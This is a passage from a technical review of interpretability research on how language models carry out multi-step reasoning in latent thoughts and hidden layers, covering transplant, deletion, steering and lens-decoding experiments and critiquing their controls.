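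The bottleneck model followed this pattern clearly. The full-latent model, which still has access to the question when it answers, followed it less clearly, and the pause-token model didn't follow it at all.

Damage could also flip a two-option answer, but a damaged model that guessed would give the second puzzle's answer at most about half the time. Copying the most effective thought raised the rate of that answer by 69.9 percentage points on eight-link puzzles with a change at depth four, which is more than guessing could produce. Guessing also wouldn't explain why deeper changes require copying later thoughts. This timing also addresses Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that a late vector may simply carry a result from an earlier step, because it shows roughly when the result first appears.

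Six thoughts have to cover as many as 12 links, so the model doesn't take exactly one link per thought. Cheng and Zhang call this process a "soft" loop. They predicted that a small change in the number of thoughts would hardly matter, and the bottleneck model kept its accuracy on long puzzles whether it had five, six or seven thoughts. The full-latent model did worse with five thoughts, and the pause-token model did worse with seven.

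### Eight components out of twenty

The network has 16 attention heads and four feed-forward layers. To find out which of these 20 components the loop needs, Cheng and Zhang replaced the output of one at a time with its average over other puzzles. They made a replacement permanent if the model still chose the same candidate at least 90% of the time and its preference between the candidates stayed close to the original. They continued until they could replace no more components, which left eight.

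On other puzzles of 7 to 12 links, the reduced model agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time. Replacing those eight components and keeping the other 12 gave 52.7% agreement, and keeping a random set of eight gave 55.8%. The reduced model also passed the transplant test, with a peak increase of 63.9 points compared with 69.9 for the full model. A circuit that reproduced the answers by another route would not be expected to respond similarly to a transplanted thought.

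The pruning applies only to the updates from one thought to the next. All 20 components still process the question and produce the answer, so the eight are only part of the algorithm.

Cheng and Zhang give specific roles to four of them, all in the last layer. The first attention head looks up links, which are statements such as "b is d". In attention, a statement's key determines whether it matches the current thought, and its value determines what is copied from it. Changing the first name in a statement affected the answer mainly through the keys, and changing the second mainly through the values, so the head finds statements by their source and retrieves their target.

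The feed-forward layer then helps turn what the head retrieved into the next thought. Cheng and Zhang replaced the head's output with its output from a search that started on the other chain, and either let the feed-forward layer respond or held the layer's output fixed. The thought moved further towards the other chain when the layer could respond. It still moved a little when the layer's output was fixed, because the head's output also bypasses the layer. Changing only the layer's output had hardly any effect.

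This is close to the search that Zhu and colleagues built by hand, and it divides the work between attention and the feed-forward step in a similar way. This model learned it in training, without being shown any intermediate steps. The result is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like the theoretical algorithm.

The first head and two others in the same layer also compare the current thought with the two candidates. To test this, the researchers made two changes that should cancel out when combined. One replaced the thought's query (the vector that attention compares with the keys) with the query from a search that started at u. The other replaced the candidates' keys with those from a graph in which t and v had swapped places. Either change alone reduced the model's preference for the correct candidate, but making both restored it, which would be unlikely if the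 changes had only caused random damage.

The candidate test also complicates the description of the algorithm as a forward search. The keys at the candidates' positions depend on the graph, so the model has computed something about where each candidate belongs while reading the question. It could be tracing links back from t and v while the thoughts move forward from r, which would also help six thoughts cover 12 links. Cheng and Zhang looked for backward search and found no consistent sign of it, but they examined only the last position of the question and the thoughts that follow, so they would have missed a backward search at the candidates' own positions.

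### How far the bottleneck forces the result

Part of the result follows from the design. All the bottleneck model's information about the answer has to pass through the six thoughts, so it would be surprising if replacing them had no effect. The model mostly lacks the backup routes that make removal hard to interpret in GPT-2. The interventions are therefore easier to interpret, but they can't show whether a model with other routes would use this one.

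The design doesn't require the search to advance with each thought. The first thought is the hidden vector at the end of the question, and a model could finish the search by then and copy the answer through the other five. In that case, a deep change would affect the first thought as much as the last. But the network has only four layers, which leaves little room to finish a long search while processing the question. GPT-2 has twelve, and the fine-tuned versions often settle on the target before their first thought.

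The full-latent model is the better guide to Coconut because it keeps access to the question. It generalised to longer puzzles almost as well as the bottleneck model, and both did clearly better than the direct and pause-token models. The model with written steps did worst. So recurrence seems to help with longer chains even without the bottleneck. But the full-latent model's transplant pattern is less clear, and Cheng and Zhang didn't look for a circuit in it, so good performance on long puzzles doesn't establish that a model uses the same loop as the bottleneck model.

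The training also differed from Coconut's. It used about 22 times as many puzzles as ProsQA has, and it had no stages or written steps. Training the full-latent network with Coconut's stages, and a twelve-layer bottleneck network without them, would show which of these differences matters. Cheng and Zhang limit their conclusions to small models on a controlled task.

### Deleting one thought at a time

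If six thoughts form a loop, each one should affect the next. Li, Bai and colleagues (a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied permutations) tested this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), using Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They set one latent thought to zero, let the model compute the later ones, and counted how often the final answer changed.

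Deleting a latent thought changed the answer on roughly 10% to 20% of school arithmetic problems for several models, and on more for some. The rate varied with the position of the deleted thought, often peaking in the middle, so the thoughts are not interchangeable. The rate was generally higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for the larger base models.

A low rate at one position is harder to interpret. In Liang and Pan's two-hop puzzles, several of CODI's thoughts held copies of the same intermediate state, so deleting one would leave that state available in the others. A high rate may be partly due to a vector of zeros being an unnatural input. Replacing the thought with an average one, or with one from another problem, would show how much of the rate is due to the missing content.

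Li and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each thought and recorded when the correct answer first appeared. On arithmetic, the share of problems solved often kept rising up to the sixth thought, but on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it levelled off after a few. This measure cannot fall, because a problem counts as solved even if the model's answer later changes. A model that guessed at random among five options after each of six thoughts would reach 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stable match avoids this problem by requiring the answer to stay the same.

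To map how a change spreads, Li and colleagues deleted thought t, stopped the model at a later thought s, and measured how far the probabilities for the correct answer had moved. They repeated this for every pair to make a table of how much each thought influenced each later one. In models that write their steps, each step mostly affected the next. In latent models, the influence often skipped intermediate thoughts, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last.

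We would expect skipping if later positions can read an early thought directly through attention, so it is evidence against a strict relay from one thought to the next. It doesn't rule out a step-by-step calculation, because a subtotal from the second thought may not be needed until the sixth. Two features of the method could exaggerate the contrast with written steps. First, Coconut was trained to answer only after its full set of thoughts, so stopping earlier may not accurately show what an intermediate thought contains. Second, in an ordinary transformer, the final-layer vector at the end of a written step affects later steps only through the word it produces, whereas in a latent model that vector is the next input.

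In a final experiment, Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions for which the same model sometimes gave either answer. They scored each thought by the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The score for the model's normal output was low from the first thought, so the output already leaned strongly towards one answer. Scores from a separate reading of the latent vector were much higher until the last thought. Li and colleagues infer that the vectors keep both answers available even after the output leans towards one. But a vector with no information about the answer would also give probabilities near one half, so the score can't be used to distinguish it from a vector that holds both answers.

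### Steering the answer

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to push the answer in a chosen direction. They used Coconut and CODI to train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with six latent thoughts. They then edited an early thought, usually the second, without changing the vector's length. One edit turned the thought towards a vector associated with an answer. Another moved it a short way in the direction that made the correct answer more likely.

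| Intervention | Answers changed | Mean change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every thought | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move it along the gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Swap in all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Swap in another problem's written steps | 95.0% | −4.51 |

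Deleting all the latent thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, while a small edit to a single thought changed twice as many. This is the clearest example of how editing a latent thought can give it more influence than it normally has. The edits put information about an answer into the vector, and the later layers responded to it. If the original thoughts had carried that much information about the answer, deleting them should have changed more answers.

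The swap moved the output towards the donor's answer in fewer than half of cases (48.3%), compared with 30.0% for written steps. It changed only 2.5% of answers and made the donor's answer slightly less likely on average, if that is the target Chang and colleagues measured. They interpret the higher rate as evidence that the swap transferred one problem's reasoning plan to another, but the results fit better with latent thoughts having little problem-specific influence. Cheng and Zhang's transplants, by contrast, produced the predicted new answer in most cases at the right depth.

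Chang and colleagues then used several kinds of edit to improve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all 120 comparisons across models, methods and tests. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, is about 24 problems out of 1,319. They describe choosing the strength of each edit on separate validation problems, but the accuracies they list for that step are identical to the test results. If they tuned the edits on the test problems, gains of this size could come from the tuning. They also report no edits of equal size in random directions, the control that made Aswal and colleagues' results on sensitive directions informative. Moving a thought towards the correct answer also requires having that answer, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use.

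### Criteria for a valid thought

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) proposes four more general conditions that a latent thought must meet to stand in for written reasoning. Causality requires the model to continue in the same way whether it receives the written reasoning or the thought. Minimality requires the thought to keep only the information from the question that the output needs. Separability requires different outputs to have distinguishable thoughts. Stability requires a thought to reflect the range of answers the model might give, not differences in wording.

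Their causality score has the same form as Aswal and colleagues' recovery score:

R = 1 − KL(written reasoning, thought) / KL(written reasoning, nothing).

On this scale, however, a score of 1 means that the thought replaces written reasoning perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the reasoning out. Scores on the two scales aren't comparable, because a thought could restore a model's own latent run exactly and still be a poor substitute for the written steps.

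Seddik and Fard add two useful controls, a random vector and the thought from a different question. For example, if a thought scores 0.70 and one from another question scores 0.65, nearly all the recovery comes from general features of the task. On GSM8k, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning's effect and beat both controls. CoLaR failed on causality, as did three methods that create latent thoughts without training. SIM-CoT's direct supervision of each step lowered the causality gain slightly compared with CODI, further evidence that this supervision doesn't reliably make thoughts more useful.

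CODI and SIM-CoT also passed the tests for separability and stability, but these are decoding tests. A linear map predicts features of the output from the latent thought, and its predictions have to beat those made from the question alone, which is a stricter baseline than chance.

No method met the minimality condition. To measure it, Seddik and Fard gave the model a thought and asked it to state the answer or restate the question. The thoughts helped little with either task. The measurement may be partly responsible, because the model was never trained to follow such instructions using latent thoughts and might fail even if the thoughts contain the information.

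Seddik and Fard prove that the four conditions are independent and that, for a finite set of inputs, a system meets all of them in their strict form exactly when its thoughts are "valid". The proof depends on their definition of validity, which requires two questions to share a thought if they lead to the same distribution of outputs. For a model that outputs only a final answer, this excludes much of what researchers look for in arithmetic tasks. Carmen's puzzle problem has subtotals of 30 and 40 and a total of 70. Another problem might reach 70 by adding 20 and 50. If the model is equally sure of both answers, a valid thought must be the same for both problems, so it can't hold either pair of subtotals. A model that used its latent thoughts as a scratchpad for these subtotals would therefore violate at least one of the strict conditions.

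## Testing the findings on questions in natural language

Unlike the generated puzzles, questions in ordinary language don't come with a list of correct steps. A question may have several valid solutions, and the steps have no fixed size, so one solver may do in a single step what another does in two. The question may also leave out facts that the model then has to recall, or the model may recall the final answer without deriving it. In computer code, the text sometimes doesn't contain enough information to determine the next state.

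School word problems are written in natural language, but the numbers are in the text and the steps are arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used GSM8k-Aug for their decoding tests because models need their latent thoughts to solve its problems.

### Searching for a complete solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions instead of single intermediate values. They took the 1,194 test problems with a complete reference solution, applied the logit lens at every latent position and kept the top ten words. They then worked backwards from the answer, checking for each number in a reference solution whether the numbers that produced it appeared at earlier positions. They ignored operators such as "+", which the lens rarely shows, and accepted a match with any of a problem's one to ten reference solutions.

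Carmen's puzzle problem has the solution 10 · 3 = 30, 5 · 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The Coconut model based on GPT-2 gives the answer 70, so the search looks for the subtotals 30 and 40. It finds 40 at the top of the list at position 4 and 30 at the top of the list at position 1. Then it looks for the numbers multiplied to get each subtotal. Position 3 lists 5 and 8, and position 0 lists 3 and 10. Every number appears before the result it leads to, so the solution counts as found.

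When this model answered correctly, the search found the reference solution in 54% of problems, or 65% with the alternative solutions included. The figure rose to 93% when numbers in the question also counted as found. For the other three models (Coconut on Llama and both versions of CODI), it was 8% to 17%, rising to 65% to 71% when numbers in the question counted.

The allowance is reasonable, since a model can read 10 and 3 from the question through attention. But it means that the search needs only 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem, because the model has already given 70 as its answer. The high figures therefore show that subtotals usually appear in a workable order. A Llama version of CODI stored two subtotals in the earlier test on templated problems, and these figures extend that result to much more varied questions. The finding that the numbers used to compute each subtotal are also readable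 holds for only one of the four models.

### What the random baseline leaves out

For comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's latent thoughts for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of problems, so ten words per position are too few to match most solutions by chance.

However, a solution borrowed from another problem is easy to reject. It usually ends in a different answer, and the search as written stops if that answer isn't among the top ten words at the answer position. Its starting numbers are also unlikely to appear in the question. A harder test would use incorrect steps that still reach the right answer, such as 10 · 8 = 80 and 80 − 10 = 70 for the Carmen problem. If the search found such decoys nearly as often as real solutions, the high recovery rates would mean much less.

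The comparison between right and wrong answers has a similar problem. When a model answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. But it could succeed only if the correct answer was among the top ten words at the answer position, which was true for 47% to 56% of the wrong answers. Right answers always meet this condition. Among the wrong answers that met it, the search must have succeeded in between 43% and 77% of cases, so the gap between right and wrong answers is smaller than it first appears.

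One of these wrong answers shows how a correct solution can be "found" in a failed attempt. The problem is to work out how much money Bailey started with if she gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The model correctly computed 40 but added it to 100 instead of subtracting it, and answered 140. The correct answer, 60, ranked sixth among its outputs. The search found both 40 and 60, so it counted the solution as present.

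The search can also miss a valid solution. In another problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's latent thoughts showed 36, 46 and the total of 122, but not 76. The model had apparently added all three numbers at once, which none of the alternative solutions did because they all had the same number of steps as the reference solution. A generator that fixes the size of each step prevents this kind of error.

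### Longer problems

Recovery falls sharply as solutions get longer. For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found 99% of two-step solutions but 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. Some decline is inevitable, because a two-step problem has one subtotal to find and a five-step problem can have four. If the chance of finding each CODI subtotal stayed at 85%, the search would succeed on about 0.85⁴, or 52%, of five-step problems. The observed rate was only 20%, so individual subtotals also become harder to read.

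Similarly, Liang and Pan found that CODI's early states became unreadable as the number of hops grew. Their explanation, that updates lose earlier information, fits word problems less well. Multiplying by a known number or subtracting 5 is reversible in ordinary arithmetic, so most steps lose nothing. Information is lost mainly when two subtotals merge, as when 30 and 40 are added to make 70. A shortage of capacity would explain the decline without any loss of information from the updates.

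Liang and Pan left open whether their account applies to natural data, and the closest later evidence is indirect. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a method that replaces spans of written reasoning with single vectors. These vectors preserved smooth logical transitions better than they preserved exact numbers. This result doesn't measure how much information each reasoning step loses or whether that loss makes the step unreadable.

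### Verifying a solution that nobody supplied

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also designed a method that, unlike the backward search, doesn't need a known solution. It treats the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position as the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could produce that number from the question's numbers, earlier results or numbers at a nearby position. To choose between these calculations, the researchers edit the question and predict how the decoded number should change.

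In their worked example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. The total number of medals awarded is 10 times what they have together. CODI on Llama shows 17 at position 2, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. Three edits test each candidate, and these three distinguish them:

| Edit to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
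| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The method then works back from the answer to link the accepted steps, and recovers 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 · 10 = 390.

Even this solution may not match the order in which the model worked. The total, 39, was the top number at position 1, before 17 appeared. It also changed correctly when the question was edited, to 41 when Ali had 23 medals and to 37 when he had 21. The method discarded position 1 because it found no calculation that gave 39, although 22 + 22 − 5 does. The model may have computed the total directly and 17 separately. A verified solution shows that each decoded number depends on the question in the expected way, but the researchers inferred the links between the numbers.

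Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the method on the 460 problems with suitable numbers. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of its three edits, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. Requiring only one is too lenient, because the wrong candidate in the medal problem also passes one edit. Coconut on Llama scored up to 49 points lower than the GPT-2 version, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points.

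Verification succeeded much less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it gets these answers wrong, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. The test may also contribute to the gap, because it requires the model to do the edited calculation correctly, and a model that fails on the original problem will often fail on a near copy. The lack of a verified solution could therefore be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, even if the model followed ordinary steps but made mistakes in them.

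Dilgren and Wiegreffe recover solutions from the models but don't claim that the models use them. Editing the question is weaker evidence of use than replacing the latent thought itself, because it changes everything computed from the question, including results the model doesn't use. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives an example of a readable number that a model may never have computed. It repeats an experiment by Kudo and colleagues, using problems such as b = 5 + 3 and a = 2 + b. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote any reasoning, a probe could read b with 64% accuracy, but further tests gave no evidence that the model had computed b by then. A linear probe can partly reconstruct a sum from the two numbers being added, because the sum is a linear function of them. The logit lens is less vulnerable to this error because it isn't trained to find the sum.

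### Facts the model has to recall

The editing method can't verify a step that depends entirely on outside knowledge, because the question contains no number to change. Two-hop factual questions have such steps. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which corresponds to an intermediate node in a graph puzzle.

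Most research on questions in natural language uses ordinary language models, which must answer immediately, without written steps or latent thoughts. It therefore tests a finding from the small transformers that searched trees, where each layer followed one more link. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same layer-by-layer order in six pretrained models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately.

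They decoded internal vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The second prompt gives a few names with short descriptions, then a placeholder for the vector. If the output describes John Lennon, the vector counts as containing him. The table shows how often they decoded the intermediate entity (here, Lennon) at the end of the first hop (here, the word "Imagine"), the average layer at which that entity first appeared, and the results of a repair experiment explained below.

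| Model | Bridge decoded: right answers | Bridge decoded: wrong answers | First layer: right | First layer: wrong | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

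The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, it appeared at layer 16.9 of 40 on average. Blocking attention from the first hop to the last word, and decoding at the last word, showed that information passed between them in most cases. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers resolve the first hop and the later layers resolve the second, so the step-by-step order found in the small models also holds here.

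As in the arithmetic experiments, readability is a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. For three of the six models, the bridge entity was about as readable in wrong answers as in right ones. Biran and colleagues attribute many failures to the model identifying the bridge too late. If it identifies Lennon too late, for example, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his wife. But the bridge appeared later in wrong answers for only four models, and for LLaMA 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers.

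Their back-patching experiment tests the timing explanation more directly. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. Like a latent thought, this gives the model another pass through layers that may hold the missing fact. Back-patching at the end of the first hop corrected 32% to 66% of wrong answers.

A repair counted as successful if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has roughly 500 combinations. With that many attempts, some will succeed by luck. Counting how often the same procedure produced a particular wrong name would show how many successes were due to luck. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

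*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that the hops occur in strict order. It reports that knowledge from a later hop can appear early at the last word and influence the answer. Biran and colleagues' averages are compatible with this. In three of their models, the final answer became readable at the last word slightly earlier than the bridge entity did there, although the bridge had appeared even earlier at the end of the first hop.

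### Recall instead of reasoning

If "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in a model's training text, the model might answer "Yoko Ono" without using Lennon as an intermediate step, which is the natural-language version of relying on a surface cue. Biran and colleagues excluded the 10% to 14% of questions that a model could still answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". This filter misses cases where the model has memorised the complete two-hop statement, because removing either part also disrupts the memorised wording. A stricter filter would drop every question whose first entity and answer appear together in the training text, but researchers often can't search that text.

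Another way to avoid the problem is to ask about combinations of facts that people rarely write down. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* uses questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. With no written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Opus 4. Some pretrained models can therefore combine facts internally with moderate accuracy. Earlier studies had mostly failed to show this once they excluded memorised answers.

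Invented facts give researchers more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The logical form is the same in both cases, so the difference probably lies in how the models store facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning. A negative result on invented facts can therefore lead researchers to underestimate what a model does with real ones.

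The training objective matters too. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out that controlled studies usually train a model only on the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. They built Baton, a family of networks that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as a token embedding. When trained only on answers, two of the three variants were almost perfect on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. When Baton was trained on every token, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell. The model could still recall both facts, but the second hop failed. A latent mechanism that works in a puzzle may be lost under ordinary language-model training.

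Models also struggle when both facts are in the prompt, so recall isn't the only obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about someone's birth year. Guessing scores 33.3%. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. A small model trained on graph puzzles can follow many more links than this, but all of its examples have the same format.

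For models with latent thoughts, the evidence on factual questions is mainly about accuracy. Amos and colleagues tested their Thinking States method on two-hop questions and word problems, and it was more accurate than the other latent methods on both. Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a latent thought contains the bridge entity. Researchers could test this by swapping in a thought from a question with a different bridge, as in the arithmetic experiments.

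Such questions could also test the role of forgetting. A model may need only a rough idea of who a novelist is to name the continent where they were born, but it must identify the novelist exactly to give their date of birth. If forgetting lets a model skip a step, the novelist's name should be harder to decode when the model answers the continent question.

### Tracking the state of a program

Li and colleagues trained transformers in their permutation experiments to output the arrangement after every action, but ordinary text rarely gives the state after each step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the same task into short Python sessions. Suppose a, b and c start as 1, 2 and 3. The program swaps a with b, then b with c, and prints c, which is now 1. The model learns by predicting the next token of the session, so only the occasional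 print statements reveal part of the state.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. Accuracy on simple swaps fell quickly as the print statements became less frequent, and the model didn't learn the task when commands rearranged all the variables at once. The transformers' earlier success at tracking permutations therefore depended partly on seeing the state at every step.

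A different architecture did carry over. DeltaNet is a recurrent network, which means that it reads a sequence while updating a stored state. For each token, it multiplies that state by

I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is a number, and then adds new information. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, this matrix swaps two stored values. At β = 1 it replaces both with their average, which loses track of which was which. Siems and colleagues compared a version that allows β up to 2 with one limited to 1 and with a transformer, all with 280 million parameters. Only the version with the larger range learned the task reliably, and it also worked on longer sessions than those in its training data.

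The theory predicts a β close to 2, so the researchers looked for a head with that value. One head in layer 12 had it for most tokens. Restricting β in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting it in any other head of the layer had no effect. The researchers had thus used a mechanism derived from an abstract puzzle to find the right component in a model trained on code-like text.

The sessions are still synthetic, and real programs can hide information that these show. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. Until a print statement reveals whether the swap happened, the correct intermediate state gives each order a probability of one half. A model may also skip a computationally heavy loop and estimate its result, or have to infer an input from an output that several inputs could produce. In these cases, a probe trained to identify a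 single state would mark a correct internal representation as uncertain or wrong. Two equally weighted states in a latent thought could also reflect uncertainty about the program's state, without the model searching several branches at once.

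## Testing the findings on larger models and other architectures

Most of the evidence about latent thoughts comes from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. These models usually produce about six latent thoughts. A few groups trained latent models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they mostly edited or deleted the thoughts and didn't check them against the correct steps. By comparison, QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, has 32.5 billion parameters and uses about 4,300 tokens on an average competition maths problem.

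The evidence on larger models and other designs is mostly indirect. Researchers have fed mixtures of words to ordinary models, decoded a model that repeats its layers, and looked for intermediate steps inside Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. None of these models learned to produce latent thoughts as Coconut and CODI models do.

### Mixing tokens without training

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, gives an ordinary language model a kind of latent thought without any training. Instead of picking one token, it feeds back an average of the likely tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

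next input = Σ pₖ · E(k).

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the 15 most probable tokens at each step. If a model could carry several of them forward at once, it would have a form of superposition without learning it.

To test this, they interrupted QwQ-32B every 50 steps and ran the network twice with the same earlier inputs, once with the mixture as the latest input and once with only the most probable token. The hidden vectors from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The logit lens also gave nearly the same readings for both runs. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, the readings hardly differed between runs from layer 20 onward.

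However, the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats. A two-token mixture with that entropy would be about 96% one token and 4% the other. Replacing it with the main token changes the input very little, so we would expect similar vectors whether or not the network can hold two candidates. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that there was little superposition to exploit. Some steps were more mixed, but the alternatives there tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different ways to solve the problem.

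They partly answer this objection with a test on Pythia-1B, an ordinary 1-billion-parameter language model. They drew several tokens at random, mixed them in equal proportions and measured the entropy of the logit lens's output at each layer. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. It stayed near the maximum in a copy with random weights, and fell gradually across successive checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining. They conclude that a model learns from pretraining to commit to one token.

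These inputs were real mixtures, but low entropy at the last layer means only that the model is confident about the next token. For example, a mixture of "Monday" and "Tuesday" could lead to a confident prediction of "morning" while the vector still held both days. The random copy is also a weak comparison because an untrained network gives a nearly uniform output for any input.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave equal weights to the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens in QwQ-32B. In the middle layers, the readings still nearly matched those for the most probable token alone. With equal weights, the input doesn't indicate which token was most probable, so the network probably recovers that from the earlier text. However, the logit lens is less reliable in the middle layers, and the differences grew again at the last layer.

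Equal mixtures did affect performance. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% with ordinary tokens, 96.8% with probability-weighted mixtures, and 94.0% with equal mixtures of three tokens, which also required about 25% more steps. If the network had treated each mixture exactly like its top token, neither the accuracy nor the number of steps should have changed.

These experiments provide no evidence that a large pretrained model searches in parallel when it receives mixed tokens, but they don't show what a 32-billion-parameter model would do after training with latent thoughts. The best evidence for superposition came from small models trained to use such thoughts from the start, and the fine-tuned models in the same study had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

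### Repeating layers instead of adding thoughts

A depth-recurrent or looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs each token. In a Coconut model, each pass adds a new position after the question. A looped model instead updates the vectors at its existing positions, so a researcher has to decode a vector for each position at each iteration.

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026), from a 30-hour BlueDot Impact research sprint, examines Huginn-3.5B, a depth-recurrent transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Von Busch applied the logit lens and a version adapted to the architecture while the model solved arithmetic and logic problems without writing out its reasoning. The decoded steps were sometimes interpretable, and they showed answers changing from wrong to right over the iterations.

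This could be step-by-step reasoning or gradual correction of a guess. Suppose a model must compute (4 + 17) · 2 + 7. If successive iterations decode to 21, 42 and 49, the model appears to be computing the subtotals. If they decode to 45, 48 and 49, it is approaching the answer without producing any correct intermediate step. Both sequences move from wrong to right, so that pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A subtotal could also appear by chance, since there are many positions and iterations where it might occur.

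Polynomial iteration would be a clearer test. For the list 7, 9, 12 modulo 50, a looped model that applied one update per iteration should show 14 and then 19 at the last position. Swapping in a state from another run should change the answer as the update rule predicts. The control would be a transformer with the same total number of layers but separate weights for each layer. An ordinary deep network can also compute steps in order, so reading 14 and then 19 wouldn't by itself be evidence that repeating the layers matters.

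### Finding intermediate steps in Claude

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of a network as if it were already in the form that the output layer expects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the vector at layer l would change the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. Averaging this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix Jₗ for each layer:

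Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ, and the reading is softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is its output layer. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix turns the formula back into the logit lens. The Jacobian lens lists words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. The two lenses agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable words earlier in the network.

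In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens recovered the steps of the calculation above. At the last position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the list first, about 70% of the way through the network. The next subtotal, 42, followed about 8% further on, and 49 appeared only in the final layers. In activation patching tests, each number affected the computation at about the depth where the lens showed it. Claude did the calculation in one pass, without latent thoughts or written steps.

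The researchers also changed intermediate concepts to test whether the answer would change as predicted. In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has a direction in the model's vectors, so the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each vector alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

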